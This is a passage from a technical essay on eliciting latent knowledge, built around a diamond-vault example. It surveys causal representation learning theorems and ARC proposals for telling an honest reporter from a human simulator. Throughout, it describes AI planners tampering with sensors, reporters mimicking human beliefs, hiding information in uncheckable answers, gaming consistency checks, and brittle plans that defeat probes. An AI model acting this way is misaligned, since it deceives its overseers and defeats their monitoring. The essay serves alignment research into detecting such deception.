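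Their main condition is that, for any two hidden variables, some environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another must intervene on the second but not the first. With 20 hidden variables, six interventional environments are enough, because one can give each variable a different set of three environments. There are exactly 20 such sets, and none contains another. The single-target theorems would have required at least 20 environments.

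In the two-sensor example, when the diamond is bolted down, the readings vary only along the column (1, 0), which belongs to B. When the bias is fixed, they vary only along (1, 1), which belongs to W. When both are fixed, the readings do not vary, so neither column can be identified. With more variables, each environment leaves a larger space of directions, and the method intersects these spaces until a single direction remains.

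By this definition, sealing a camera against tampering is an intervention on T. Two periods of data could therefore meet the pair condition for W and T. In the first, the diamond is bolted down while the camera is exposed to tampering, and in the second, the camera is sealed while the diamond can move. A dataset of concealed thefts doesn't help meet the condition because both variables are fixed, with the diamond always gone and the feed always fake.

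Lee and colleagues also need two baseline datasets between which the variance of each variable's noise changes by a different factor. For two variables, factors of 4 and 9 would work, but 4 and 4 would not. They use these datasets to recover the causal graph, by a calculation equivalent to the search for extremes above. Their error bound for the mixing matrix shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

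*Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2023) allows every mechanism to change in every dataset. In its linear setting with $d$ hidden variables, $d$ sufficiently varied environments are enough, whereas soft interventions on one variable at a time can require a number proportional to $d^2$. Changing several mechanisms at once can therefore be more informative than changing one at a time, if the changes differ from one another.

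They assume that all environments have the same causal graph and that the strengths of its arrows vary enough. A thief who always adjusts the sensor by the same rule, such as $B = -W + N$, violates the second assumption because the strength of the arrow from W to B never changes. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (Chen, Liu and Wang, 2026) keeps both assumptions but relaxes those about noise, requiring only that the noise terms be independent and at most one of them normal.

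**General environments with nonlinear mixing.** Ng and colleagues extend the approach to almost any smooth, invertible mixing function. The environments may involve soft interventions on several unknown targets. The hidden variables must have normal noise and the same graph in every environment, and their causal relations can't all be linear throughout. The changes must also vary enough that certain derivatives of the log density are linearly independent across environments. Choosing the mechanisms' parameters at random for each environment would almost certainly meet this condition. The condition would fail if the variances of W and T always rose and fell together.

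One of their examples has the same graph as the vault, with W and T both causing S. The theorem recovers one variable that depends only on W, another that depends only on T, and a third that may mix S with both. That is enough to separate the diamond from the tampering. By their formula, it takes at least 18 environments. (The paper appeared in 2025. In the revision of April 2026, Ng and colleagues removed a claim that their result is stronger than Jin and Syrgkanis's.)

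The result is worse for the robber who alters the camera first, because he adds an arrow from T to W. Suppose $W = cT + N$, where $c$ differs between datasets, and consider the mixture $W' = W + T$. Then

$$W' = (c+1)\,T + N,$$

which has the same form and, unless $c$ happens to be −1, the same graph. Soft interventions cannot tell us whether we have recovered W or W′. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable with soft interventions, even on one variable at a time. A perfect intervention on W would remove it, because W would then be independent of T while W′ would not.

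The order of events therefore matters. A thief who takes the diamond first and then hides the theft adds an arrow from W to T instead. The recovered tampering variable may then contain some of W, but the recovered world state still contains none of T.

Concealment also conflicts with faithfulness, which both Ng and colleagues and von Kügelgen and colleagues assume. Under faithfulness, hidden variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it, so influences along different paths cannot cancel. Von Kügelgen and colleagues justify this by noting that influences with random strengths would cancel exactly with probability zero, but a thief tries to make them cancel. When he sets the bias to $B = -W + N$, the diamond's direct effect on the first sensor cancels its effect through the bias, so the reading is independent of W despite two causal paths from W. Faithfulness then fails if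 that reading is one of the hidden variables.

Even if W and T never change separately, it may still be possible to separate the pair from everything else. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves a result of this kind for perfect interventions on several variables at once, when the causal graph is known. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, October 2026) requires neither the graph nor the intervention targets to be known, and it allows soft interventions. Its theorem recovers the set of variables that the interventions affected, without determining which is which. In the vault, it could separate W and T from the lighting, but not from each other.

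The block must also contain every cause of its variables, so if a robber influences both W and T, the block has to include him. Finally, the changes must cover all the directions in the block. Raising the variances of W and B by the same factor changes the slope of the log density only along $(W, B)$, but the theorem requires two directions. Using a different common factor gives the same direction again.

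Acartürk and colleagues tested the approach on images of a simulated robot arm with six joints. When the interventions changed one joint at a time, the method learned the joint angles without labels during training. Compared with a supervised system trained on labels for 5% of the dataset, its errors were similar on some joints and about 60% higher on one. With labels for the whole dataset, the supervised system's errors were 7 to 31 times smaller than the unlabelled method's.

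A second experiment is closer to a planner that moves several things at once. In continuous video, each environment favoured movement of one joint, but the other joints moved too, which violated the theorem's conditions. With a 32-dimensional representation, the coordinates reserved for the joints explained 61% of the variation in joint angles, compared with 23% when training aimed only to reconstruct the images. This is encouraging for imperfect interventions, but it measures how much information those coordinates contain about the joints, not whether the method separated one joint from another. The cameras also stayed fixed, so the experiment did not test whether the method can distinguish movement of the arm from a fault in the camera's view.

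## Working out which recovered variable is the world state

Suppose the vault meets the assumptions of one of these theorems, and a method recovers every hidden variable from the footage. The owner then has a list of perhaps 20 numbers for each clip. One of them stands for the diamond, but the theorem doesn't determine which one or what its values mean.

### Order and scale

The scale is the easier of the two to fix. Let W be the diamond's distance from its pedestal, and suppose the vault's walls are 3 metres from the pedestal in every direction. The recovered variable might be $W^3$, and then a value above 27 means the diamond is outside. It could also be $-e^{W}$, and then a value below about −20 means the same thing. Both versions fit the data equally well. Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) argue in *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* that a cut-off on a continuous variable therefore has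 no stable meaning until something else fixes the variable's scale.

A continuous, invertible rescaling of one variable either always rises or always falls, so sorting the clips by the recovered value also sorts them by the diamond's distance, though possibly in reverse. If the owner can find out where the diamond really was in clips of their choice, they need at most eleven checks for 1,000 clips, one to learn which end of the list is which and ten to find the boundary by halving the range each time.

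All of this assumes that the owner is sorting by the right variable. The yes-or-no version of the vault shows how hard it can be to tell. The footage shows a diamond if the diamond is there or if someone has altered the camera, so

$$S = W \text{ or } T.$$

Exchanging the two hidden variables gives $W' = T$ and $T' = W$. The sensor's rule is still "$W'$ or $T'$", and the graph still has one arrow from each variable into S. Only the base rates differ. In the earlier numerical example, the diamond was there 90% of the time and the camera was altered 5% of the time. In the exchanged model, the diamond is there 5% of the time and the camera is altered 90% of the time. Either way, the footage shows an empty pedestal in $0.1 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of clips.

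An owner who knows that diamonds usually stay put and that tampering is rare can use these base rates to tell which recovered variable is which in ordinary footage. This would go wrong on footage from plans that the search chose, if those plans altered the camera 95% of the time and kept the diamond in place 90% of the time. Tampering would then be more common than the diamond staying in place, so the owner would mistake the tampering variable for the diamond variable.

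Two-valued variables have no scale, but we still have to work out which value means "yes". Two variables can be labelled in eight ways, because there are two ways to order them and four ways to assign 0 and 1. Requiring the sensor's rule to be "or" leaves only the true labelling and the one that swaps the two variables.

### Results for two-valued variables

Most of the theorems compared earlier concern continuous variables, so the yes-or-no vault needs separate results. Lee and Gu (2025), in *On Theoretical Identifiability of Discrete Latent Causal Graphical Models*, study binary hidden variables with almost any kind of observation. They treat the order of the variables and the choice of which value is 0 as ambiguities that no method can resolve without further assumptions. They also prove that identifiability requires each hidden variable to affect at least three observed variables, and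 that the set of observed variables affected by one hidden variable must not contain the set affected by another. A vault with a single camera reading fails both requirements.

Zhang and colleagues' method requires no interventions and only one dataset, but it requires enough sensors of the right kinds. Two hidden variables require at least five sensors. The owner might install two scales under the pedestal, two seals on the camera's housing and the camera itself. The diamond affects the scales, tampering affects the seals, and both affect the camera. The data then determine the hidden variables up to their order, except for a negligible set of parameter values. The 0s and 1s can't be swapped because Zhang and colleagues assume that each sensor responds most strongly when all of its causes are present.

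The "or" camera violates that assumption, since a diamond and a fake picture together look no different from either alone. It also violates Lee and Gu's assumption that every combination of a sensor's causes produces a different distribution of readings, because three of the four combinations here produce the same picture. A camera whose fakes are slightly imperfect could satisfy both assumptions.

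The five-sensor design also assumes that nobody who alters the camera can reach the scales. If the owner knows this, they can easily name the variables, because the one that affects the scale readings represents the diamond. But if tampering can reach the scales too, each new way of tampering is another hidden variable that needs its own sensors.

### Where the human simulator fits

The list of hidden variables so far has no entry for what a person would believe, and it doesn't need one. A person's belief depends on the footage and the visible actions, and the footage depends on W, T and the other hidden variables, so belief can be computed from the list.

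A reporter can compute it too. Let $v$ be the recovered variables, $v_i$ the one that stands for the diamond and $\hat g$ the recovered mixing function, which turns $v$ back into footage. Then

$$R_{\text{direct}} = \tau(v_i), \qquad R_{\text{human}} = \beta\big(\hat g(v), a\big),$$

where $\tau$, $\beta$ and $a$ are, as before, the translation, the human inference and the planned actions. In the yes-or-no vault, the direct reporter reads W and the human simulator answers "yes" if W or T is 1. Perfect recovery makes both reporters possible. In fact it guarantees that the human simulator is possible, because a complete list of hidden variables is enough to rebuild the footage. On training clips without tampering, the two still tie.

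Recovering the variables changes which reporter is simpler. The earlier argument against penalising complexity was that a large predictor might make the direct reporter's translation very long. Once a separate variable stands for the diamond, the direct reporter only has to read that variable, while the human simulator has to combine several and then reason as a person would. The encoder that recovers the variables now does the translation. It is trained on the differences between datasets, without human answers, so its training doesn't reward imitating a person. This seems to be the best argument for using causal representation learning on this problem.

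### Letting the reporter read only one variable

Developers could exploit that difference by allowing the reporter to read only one recovered variable. This rules out the human simulator, which needs at least two. Suppose that, in the vault with 5% tampering, the labels come from someone who believes the footage. A reporter that reads W disagrees with 0.5% of the labels. The best reporter that reads T ignores it and always answers "yes", which disagrees with 9.5%. Training therefore selects the reporter that reads W, even though some labels are wrong. Without the restriction, it would select the human simulator, which disagrees with none.

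Unfortunately, this is the base-rate rule again. The labels equal S, and swapping W and T leaves S unchanged, so training on the labels can favour one of the two only because it is more common. If the diamond were there 5% of the time and the camera were altered 90% of the time, training would favour T by the same margin.

Labels from clips without tampering work better, because T does not vary in those clips and only W can explain why the labels differ. The encoder's unlabelled training datasets would still need to include tampering to separate T from W, but nobody would have to label it. An owner can often vouch for a period in which nobody had access to the camera.

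The restriction fails if S is on the list. S is on the list, possibly mixed with W and T, in the theorem by Ng and colleagues that recovers both causes and their common effect. If the labels come from footage with some undetected tampering, a reporter that reads S matches all of them, so training favors it over one that reads W. The restriction also fails if the recovered W contains a little of T. In *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025), Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane call this concept leakage and note that it can happen even when people label the concepts directly. For example, a network that learns "cow" from pictures taken in Switzerland may include mountains in the concept.

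### Attaching the name

Fokkema and colleagues start with what the identifiability theorems guarantee, which is recovered variables that are correct except for their order and scale. They use a small set of cases for which the true values of the human concepts are known. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the recovered variables at once, with a penalty (the group lasso) that pushes the whole contribution of an unhelpful variable towards zero. They match the concept to the variable with the largest remaining contribution, and a final step ensures that no two concepts are matched to the same variable. The regression also gives the scale.

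Their theorem gives a sufficient number of labelled cases, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of recovered variables. In the simplest version, with a 5% chance of error, going from 20 recovered variables to 40 raises the number of labelled cases by about 11%. The theorem requires the correlation between any two recovered variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07.

A planner can easily push the correlation above that limit. In the vault with 5% tampering, selecting plans by their footage raises the correlation between "the diamond is gone" and "the camera is altered" from zero to about 0.31. The guarantee would no longer hold, though in simulations by Fokkema and colleagues the method often worked with correlations well above the limit.

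They also tested the method on rendered images of objects whose position, rotation and lighting varied. With 10 labelled images, its linear version matched 49% of the variables wrongly. The error fell to 34% with 20 images, 3% with 100 and zero with 1,000. The number of labels needed depends heavily on how well the earlier recovery step separated the variables. In simulated time series with ten hidden variables, 20 labelled cases were enough after one recovery method. After another, which had separated the variables much less well, the error was still 20% with 100 cases.

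Collecting a hundred labels is practical, even if someone has to open the vault and look each time. But in these experiments, the simulator supplied the true values as labels. An owner who labels from footage can get equally accurate labels only on clips that show the vault as it really was.

Known intervention targets can identify the world-state variable without anyone labeling individual clips. Suppose one recovered variable equals 1 in 90% of ordinary clips and another equals 1 in 5%. For a month, a guard keeps the diamond out of the vault on 80% of days, chosen at random. If the first variable equals 1 in 20% of that month's clips and the second stays at 5%, the first variable represents whether the diamond is in the vault, and 1 means "present".

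This relies on his visits having no other effect. If he bumps the camera whenever he moves the diamond, both variables change. They also change if thieves notice that the diamond is missing and leave the camera alone, because W then affects T. Less obviously, the owner finds the variable for whatever the guard actually moved, which will be a replica if someone swapped the diamond for one before the month began.

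The causal order is a weaker clue. In the basic vault, W and T both affect S and neither affects the other, so their positions in the graph are identical. An arrow between them would make their positions different. But Lee and Gu use a single dataset, as do Zhang and colleagues, and a single dataset can't show which way the arrow points if W and T are the only hidden variables.

Interventions can settle the direction, but the owner also has to know whether robbers alter the camera first or hide the theft afterwards. An owner who expects one kind of robber and gets the other will exchange the names. (The penalty on downstream variables by Christiano and colleagues relies on a related clue, the order in which the predictor computes things.)

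### Recovering only the concepts that matter

An owner who cares about the diamond may not want all 20 variables. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024) proves identifiability only for the concepts someone has chosen. It defines a concept as an affine subspace, a set of points where certain weighted sums of the hidden variables have fixed values. If the hidden variables include the diamond's east and north coordinates, "five metres along the corridor" can be a concept even when the corridor runs north-east and no single variable measures distance along it.

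Recovering $n$ concepts takes $n+2$ datasets, however many hidden variables there are. Two concepts, such as the diamond's position and the sensor's bias, would take four. The mixing function still has to be injective, and the order, scales and offsets of the recovered concepts remain unknown.

Whoever assembles the datasets could name the recovered variables, since they know which concept each dataset varies. But the definition of a concept fits sensor evidence as well as it fits the world state. In the two-sensor example, the first reading, $S_1 = W + B$, is a weighted sum of the diamond's position and the sensor's bias. If the owner sorts clips into datasets by where the diamond appears to be, the method may correctly recover the apparent position.

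*Concept Modulation Models*, from June 2026, considers whether a recovered concept can be trusted in new conditions. In its models, an attribute such as the month determines a "modulator", which sets the distribution of the concepts, and the concepts then produce the footage. For an attribute $a$ and a reference $a_0$, the attribute potential is

$$\log p(c \mid a) - \log p(c \mid a_0),$$

where $c$ stands for the concepts. If the guard shifts the diamond's average position from 0 to 1, for example, the potential is $w - \tfrac12$, the logarithm of the density ratio from the earlier proof. Under the paper's conditions, two models that fit every recorded month differ only by a transformation of the concepts that preserves all the recorded potentials. They make the same forecast for a new month exactly when the transformation preserves that month's potential as well.

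Suppose that the recorded months differ only in how the diamond moves, and that W and T are independent standard normals. A rival model could have the correct W but reverse the sign of T whenever W is negative, and it would still fit every recorded month. If T averaged 1 instead of 0 in a new month, the rival and the correct model would forecast different footage. A reporter that reads W would be unaffected, but an owner who used the rival's T as a tampering alarm would get misleading readings.

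It may also be possible to find concepts without anyone choosing them. In *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, Goyal, Daumé and colleagues work directly with language model activations. They object to labels because labels favour concepts that are easy to annotate. That is a fair worry for the vault, where "there is a diamond on the screen" is much easier to annotate than "there is a diamond in the room".

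One method sorts a model's behaviour into groups and looks for the smallest changes that move an input from one group to another. In the main example, a language model judges whether someone earns a six-figure salary, and its answers depend on the person's occupation and sometimes on their gender. The method provably recovers the concepts up to order and scale if, for each concept, some switch between behaviours can be caused by changing that concept alone but not by changing any other single concept. On synthetic data, the average correlation with the true concepts was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.60 to 0.86 for methods without this constraint.

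The yes-or-no vault violates the condition. If the predictor forecasts only a diamond or an empty pedestal, and the pedestal starts out empty, then either returning the diamond or faking the picture changes the forecast. Neither W nor T is therefore the only concept that can change it. A predictor whose forecasts differed in more ways might meet the condition, but a good fake is designed to remove those differences.

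### When no variable matches the human concept

There may be no single recovered variable that corresponds to the diamond being in the vault, though everything so far has assumed there is one. Sparse autoencoders are networks that split a model's activations into features that people can try to interpret. Goyal and colleagues mention that one of these networks can split "Einstein" into features such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", which each make sense but don't individually represent Einstein.

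If the human concept depends on only a few variables, the reporter can read just those. Fokkema and colleagues extend their method to concepts that depend on a group of variables. For example, if the predictor has separate variables for the diamond's three coordinates, the reporter could read all three and nothing about the camera, so it still couldn't act as a human simulator.

That protection weakens as the group grows. In the predictor with one variable for the contents of each point in space, the diamond could be at any point, so the reporter has to read them all. But a screen in front of the camera also occupies some of those points. A reporter that reads every point therefore has enough information to work out what the camera shows, and from that what a person would believe. The restriction to relevant variables then no longer excludes the human simulator.

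Christiano and colleagues use the term ontology identification for the problem of matching a human's concepts to those of a predictor that uses a tidy probabilistic model. The predictor's concepts may be lower-level than ours, such as points in space or atoms, or higher-level. For example, a predictor might forecast society from principles about memes, without representing what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where the predictor's internal quantities are neither higher- nor lower-level versions of ours and people might not recognise them as concepts.

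One proposal, called imitative generalisation, is to have people adopt the predictor's way of thinking. It involves searching for the changes to a person's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. The person then labels clips using the improved model. But the best model for prediction may have no node for "diamond", in which case people could use it to forecast footage but not to label where the diamond is.

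Christiano and colleagues still think that people might recognise the right correspondence if they saw it. They compare this to being given the code of a simulation that contains us, along with the program that renders it as video. Finding ourselves in the code might take years, but the correct match could be obvious once we had it. They had no general procedure for recognising such a match, and without one, a search for a reporter that gives convincing answers could return the human simulator.

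## Interventions on which the two maps give different answers

The human simulator's answers look right to the people who check them, so a search for convincing answers can't rule it out. To rule it out, someone has to produce a clip on which its answer is wrong, and know that the answer is wrong without relying on the footage.

### Disagreement and an independent label

Take a yes-or-no question and an intervention that produces new clips. Let $d$ be the share of those clips on which the two reporters disagree, and $q$ the share of the disagreements on which the label matches the direct reporter. Each disagreement costs exactly one of them a mark, and on all other clips they score alike, so

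$$\text{error}_{\text{human}} - \text{error}_{\text{direct}} = d\,(2q-1).$$

If $d=0$, the difference is zero however good the labels are, which is why better labels on the easy clips did not help.

Clips on which the reporters disagree are misleading without independent labels. Suppose a thief loops old footage every night and the labels come from someone watching the screen. The reporters disagree on every clip, but $q=0$, so each clip counts against the direct reporter.

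Even without labels, clips on which the two maps disagree can help find mistakes in the training labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest checking which training examples push the reporter towards the human simulator's answers on these clips, for instance with influence functions, which estimate how much each example affects a trained model. People could then recheck or discard those examples' labels. This would remove mistakes that favour the human simulator, but both maps would still fit the remaining labels equally well.

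The predictor's inputs must also contain some trace of what happened. Otherwise the trick makes the direct reporter wrong too, and $d$ is zero again. A useful trick leaves traces that a person watching can't interpret. The easiest way to do this is probably to use the vault's own actuators, because the predictor receives every command, but a person can't follow a long list of them.

These are the main candidates:

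| Intervention | Mechanism changed | Direct reporter | Human simulator | Source of the label | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay old footage and remove the diamond | W and T together | No | Yes | The crew that removed it | Theft and tampering coincide |
| Fake a theft and leave the diamond | T | Yes | No | The crew | A rule that reverses altered footage may also fit |
| Randomise both | W and T separately | Follows the diamond | Follows the footage | Record of the coin tosses | Covers only tricks the crew knows |
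| Let a trusted operator tamper | T, often W too | Follows the diamond if the predictor detects the trick | What an onlooker would believe | The operator | A simulator with better inference |
| Show the labeller held-out sensors | None in the vault | Follows the diamond | Follows the original sensors | A person reading all the sensors | A simulator that predicts the extra sensors |
| Compare near-identical plans | A small change to T | Tampering in both | Tampering only where it shows | Inference from the visible case | Brittle plans, and reporters that learn to look consistent |
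| Alter the predictor's activations | None in the vault | Changes with the part that represents W | Changes only if the forecast does | No outside source | Fake interventions |

### Staging thefts and fakes

In the replay, a crew sends commands that loop yesterday's feed and lower the diamond through the floor. The footage shows a diamond, so the human simulator answers "yes", but the crew know the correct answer is "no". One such clip distinguishes the human simulator from the direct reporter, but not the direct reporter from one that has learned to detect tampering and answers "no" whenever it does.

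Faking a theft rules out that tampering detector. The feed shows an empty pedestal while the diamond stays in place, so the right answer is "yes" even though someone has tampered with the feed.

An odd rule still fits the two staged cases (the replay and the fake theft) and every ordinary clip. The rule is to believe a working camera and report the opposite of what an altered one shows. It fails only when someone loops old footage of the diamond without taking the diamond.

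Randomising both variables covers that case. For each clip, the crew toss one coin to decide whether the diamond stays and another to decide whether the camera plays a loop of it. The coins select the commands, which give the predictor the information it needs, and the first coin's recorded result is the label. These are perfect interventions on W and T, provided the commands for one don't affect the other.

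The loop always shows a diamond, as in the earlier yes-or-no vault, so the reporters disagree when the diamond is gone and the loop is playing. That happens in a quarter of the clips. If clips are independent, the chance that $n$ of them include at least one disagreement is $1-(1-d)^n$, and for that to reach 95% we need

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-d)}.$$

With $d = 0.25$ this gives 10.4, so 11 clips are enough. In the vault with ordinary thefts and 5% tampering, $d$ was 0.005 and the formula gives 597.6, or 598 clips. Someone would have to check the vault independently after all 598, because on average only about three would matter and nobody knows in advance which ones.

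The figure of 11 clips assumes that the predictor detects every trick. If it misses four tricks in five and represents the diamond as present, the direct reporter gives the same wrong answer as the human simulator on those clips. The disagreement rate then falls to 5%, which raises the number of clips needed to 59.

A single informative clip breaks an exact tie between two particular reporters. Ruling out every other rule based on W and T, including the one that reverses the footage, requires clips from all four combinations of diamond and camera. Sixteen randomised clips have a 96% chance of covering all four.

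More randomised clips are needed if the training set also contains bad labels. In the earlier example, 10,000 clips labelled from footage included about 50 that counted against the direct reporter. On average, one in four randomised clips supplies a correct disagreement, so more than 200 would be needed to outweigh those 50.

A high disagreement rate also helps when training is biased towards the human simulator, for example by a penalty on complexity. Training on the randomised clips can still select the direct reporter as long as its extra penalty is below 0.25. On the ordinary distribution with perfect labels, the limit would be 0.005.

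A simulated vault would make all this much easier, since the simulator's own record supplies the label. People proposed this when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to elicit latent knowledge (ELK). ARC's *ELK prize results* covers 197 proposals and groups most of them by the counterexample that defeats them. For simulations, the worry is that nobody can build a wide enough range of realistic ones, so a reporter might translate directly in the simulated vault and do something else in the real one.

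### A trusted operator

A crew with two coins and one trick will soon run out of new cases to stage. In the strategy from Christiano and colleagues mentioned at the start, a trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the onlookers. This produces more variety because the operator keeps inventing tricks.

The operator has an advantage over an onlooker because the operator knows where to look. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9. An onlooker thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the camera is fine. If onlookers think of three vulnerabilities at random, they miss the right one 97% of the time. When the onlooker misses it and the diamond is gone, a reporter that imitates the onlooker is wrong, and the operator's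 label shows the error.

The counterexample is a reporter that imitates a more thorough person. It checks the commands for all hundred vulnerabilities, finds number 9 and answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues describe this as better inference in the human's Bayes net. The operator chose the trick using concepts that people have, so an onlooker who considered the right hypothesis could have understood it.

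Perfect inference is out of reach, as the earlier encryption example showed, but the bad reporter needs only enough to do as well as the direct reporter. If the predictor forecasts that a hacked camera will show a diamond, it must have identified the hack, so the trick was possible to find. If the predictor missed the hack, the direct reporter gets the clip wrong too. (This leaves open whether the search would be cheap, which is the same question about computation time that came up with the speed penalty.)

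The two maps give different answers later, when the planner uses an attack that no human would recognise. In the report's example, the attack corrupts memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about, under conditions that look innocuous to them. The direct reporter reads from the predictor that the camera image is false, while the thorough simulator finds none of the hundred vulnerabilities and answers that all is well. Imitating the operator instead of the onlooker would not help, because an operator who had stumbled on those commands would be just as surprised.

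Labelling with AI assistance extends this limit. Assistants could teach the operator about transistors, and the operator could then stage the memory attack and label it. Even assuming that such assistants are honest and effective, Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample. Training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can follow. They compare a model that predicts how a protein folds with one that can explain why. If explanation takes more computation than prediction, a developer with limited computation will end up with a predictor that has learned about attacks its operators don't know about.

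### Sensors the planner does not optimise for

Labels can also come from a second set of sensors. The predictor is trained on the first set, and the labeller uses both. If a plan produces misleading camera footage but not misleading readings from a seismograph under the floor, the labeller can tell that something is wrong, but the human simulator cannot detect it because it uses only the footage.

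The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* answers this with a simulator that predicts what every sensor would record, including the extra ones, and gives the answer a person would reach from all the readings. This need not take much more computation than the original human simulator. The AI system might notice the extra sensors or infer their likely locations from the owner's past behaviour, and if it is unsure whether a sensor exists, it can include a predicted reading anyway. The new labels therefore rule out a simulator that uses only the camera footage, but they don't rule out this one.

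In *some hacky elk ideas*, John Wentworth proposes using the extra sensors without a reporter. The predictor forecasts the readings of every sensor, but the planner chooses actions using the forecasts for only some of them. The planner gains nothing by fooling the other sensors, and it will not do so if that takes any resources it could use elsewhere. The owner compares the forecasts for the two groups of sensors, and a mismatch is evidence of tampering.

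This precaution seems sensible, but the planner can fool the held-out sensors even though it has no reason to. If two cameras hang side by side, a screen that blocks one also blocks the other. The more cameras the planner has to satisfy, the more it gains from a single trick that fools them all, such as a counterfeit diamond, and that trick would fool the held-out cameras too. Sensors that rely on different physics are harder to fool with one trick.

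Passing the held-out sensor test is also weaker evidence when the test is reused, as comments on *some hacky elk ideas* explain. Suppose half of all designs are honest and a tenth of the dishonest ones pass by luck. A design that passes is then honest with probability 91%. If several designs in a row fail, the owner should suspect that most designs cheat. If the owner comes to think only one in ten is honest, a pass raises the probability of honesty to just 53%.

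An outside thief is a harder case, since he does want to fool every sensor. If he doesn't know about a tiny flaw in the diamond, his fake won't have it, and the owner can compare the later footage with the earlier footage. A thief who uses the real diamond to generate the fake readings leaves no such difference. The predicted readings may then be identical with and without the theft, and only the planned actions can distinguish the two. (If the thief can also run the predictor, he can read its forecast and do the opposite.)

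**Sensors that nobody has built.** The owner could train a model to predict a sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, and then ask about hundreds of sensors that don't exist. But every training example would come from an installed sensor. A capable model might have learned to predict what the dataset records for a given description, and if it can detect that a sensor doesn't exist, that prediction could be anything. The right answer is also unclear if the planner would have found the sensor and altered it, because the reading that the sensor "would have shown" might then be the false one.

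The owner could also investigate afterwards by running an experiment. For example, an AI system might guide the owner through building an X-ray machine that shows the vault is empty. The Alignment Research Center raises two problems with this approach. First, the instruments that record the result may have been altered, or the experimental equipment may no longer do what the owner thinks it does. Second, a proposed experiment can itself be a new act of tampering that produces alarming evidence when nothing was wrong in the vault. Restricting the owner to experiments simple enough to understand avoids the second problem but makes it less likely that any experiment will work.

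If exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than faking new evidence, the owner could be suspicious of any vault where a short experiment gives alarming results. But suppose that undoing $10N+100$ steps of tampering takes $N$ steps. Tampering that lasted 200 steps then takes 10 to expose, which is easy to recognise. Tampering from scratch takes at least 100 steps by the same formula, so after more than 1,100 steps of tampering, exposing it takes longer than faking it would, and the most thoroughly altered vaults would look the cleanest.

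### Pairs of nearly identical plans

Some clips can help to label others. Suppose two plans have almost the same commands and produce almost the same footage, but the tampering is obvious in one clip and invisible in the other. The direct reporter reports tampering in both, while the human simulator reports it only where it is visible. Comparing the two answers may therefore expose the human simulator, even though each answer looks reasonable by itself.

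Such pairs should exist if a would-be tamperer has to specify the picture that the camera will display. With the specification changed to something impossible, such as a diamond floating in mid-air, nearly the same commands produce tampering that anyone can see. The label for the covert plan then comes from this visible version, so it does not depend on the false footage.

The Alignment Research Center objects that covert plans may be brittle, so that a small change stops the tampering instead of exposing it. For example, an AI system's first action might be to install a device that cuts the power unless a hash of its next 50,000 actions (a short fingerprint computed from all of them) has a certain value. Changing action 34,279 to display the floating diamond would then trigger the device, and no tampering would take place. In a less contrived case, small early changes to the environment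 have large later effects. The plan for a different picture might then differ from the beginning, and a person comparing the two lists of commands would see no resemblance.

Two cases can also have identical footage but different realities, as with the perfect fake earlier. The human simulator must give the same answer in both cases, while the direct reporter can answer differently. Several entrants in ARC's contest therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's state.

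The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter can compute the probabilities a person would assign after seeing the footage, then pick an answer at random in those proportions, using the predictor's state as the random seed. In the vault with 5% tampering, the diamond is gone in 0.55% of the clips that show a diamond. A random reporter that knew those odds would answer "no" on 0.55% of such clips, exactly as often as the direct reporter does. Its answers would vary just as much, but it would catch only about one hidden theft in 180, so checking for variation can't replace having a label for the particular clip.

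Rewarding a reporter for information that helps another AI system is harder to exploit in this way, but the reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. If the developers remove that information, the reporter can still encode it in answers that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. In a vault where tampering is possible, nobody can check the answer about whether tampering took place, so the reporter can use that answer in the same way.

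A related proposal uses a series of near-identical thefts. A robber raises a screen in front of the camera in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The direct reporter gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "gone" to "safe". Training could penalise a reporter for changing its answer suddenly between clips that put the predictor in similar states. But the predictor might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then change its state only slightly, even though the world it represents would be very different, so the direct reporter would also switch suddenly.

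Christiano and colleagues also look for inconsistencies in the statistics of many answers, where no single pair looks inconsistent. In their example, a robber will take the diamond unless the system stops him, which happens 1% of the time. Some plans have an innocuous-looking feature X, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly, which raises the chance of undetected tampering to 49%. The predictor has learned this. People can notice X but don't know what it does, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

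Given X, the diamond looks safe in about half of the clips. The direct reporter treats tampering and a successful defence as independent, so it reports tampering 49% of the time, a safe diamond 1% of the time and both 0.5% of the time. The human simulator infers the cause of the good footage from the human's odds, which make the two explanations equally likely. It reports each in about 25% of clips but both in only about 0.25%, where independence would give 6%. (Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% instead of 0.25%, which is the share among clips where the diamond looks safe.) A person who didn't know how X worked could still find it strange that two unrelated events almost never coincide.

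Penalising such correlations favours the direct reporter until a reporter learns to look consistent. Such a reporter could start from the human simulator's answers and adjust them to cancel the correlations a checker would find suspicious. This requires determining the direction of people's errors about X. Running the full predictor many times to do this would be slow, but a model only twice the size of the human's might be enough, and it would use very little compute compared with a predictor a trillion times larger.

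Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists, because otherwise the consistency checks alone would determine the truth. They call this argument far from watertight. Checks drawn at random from a very large number of possible comparisons might still make honest answering the easiest way to pass, but nobody has shown which checks would do this.

### Altering the predictor's activations

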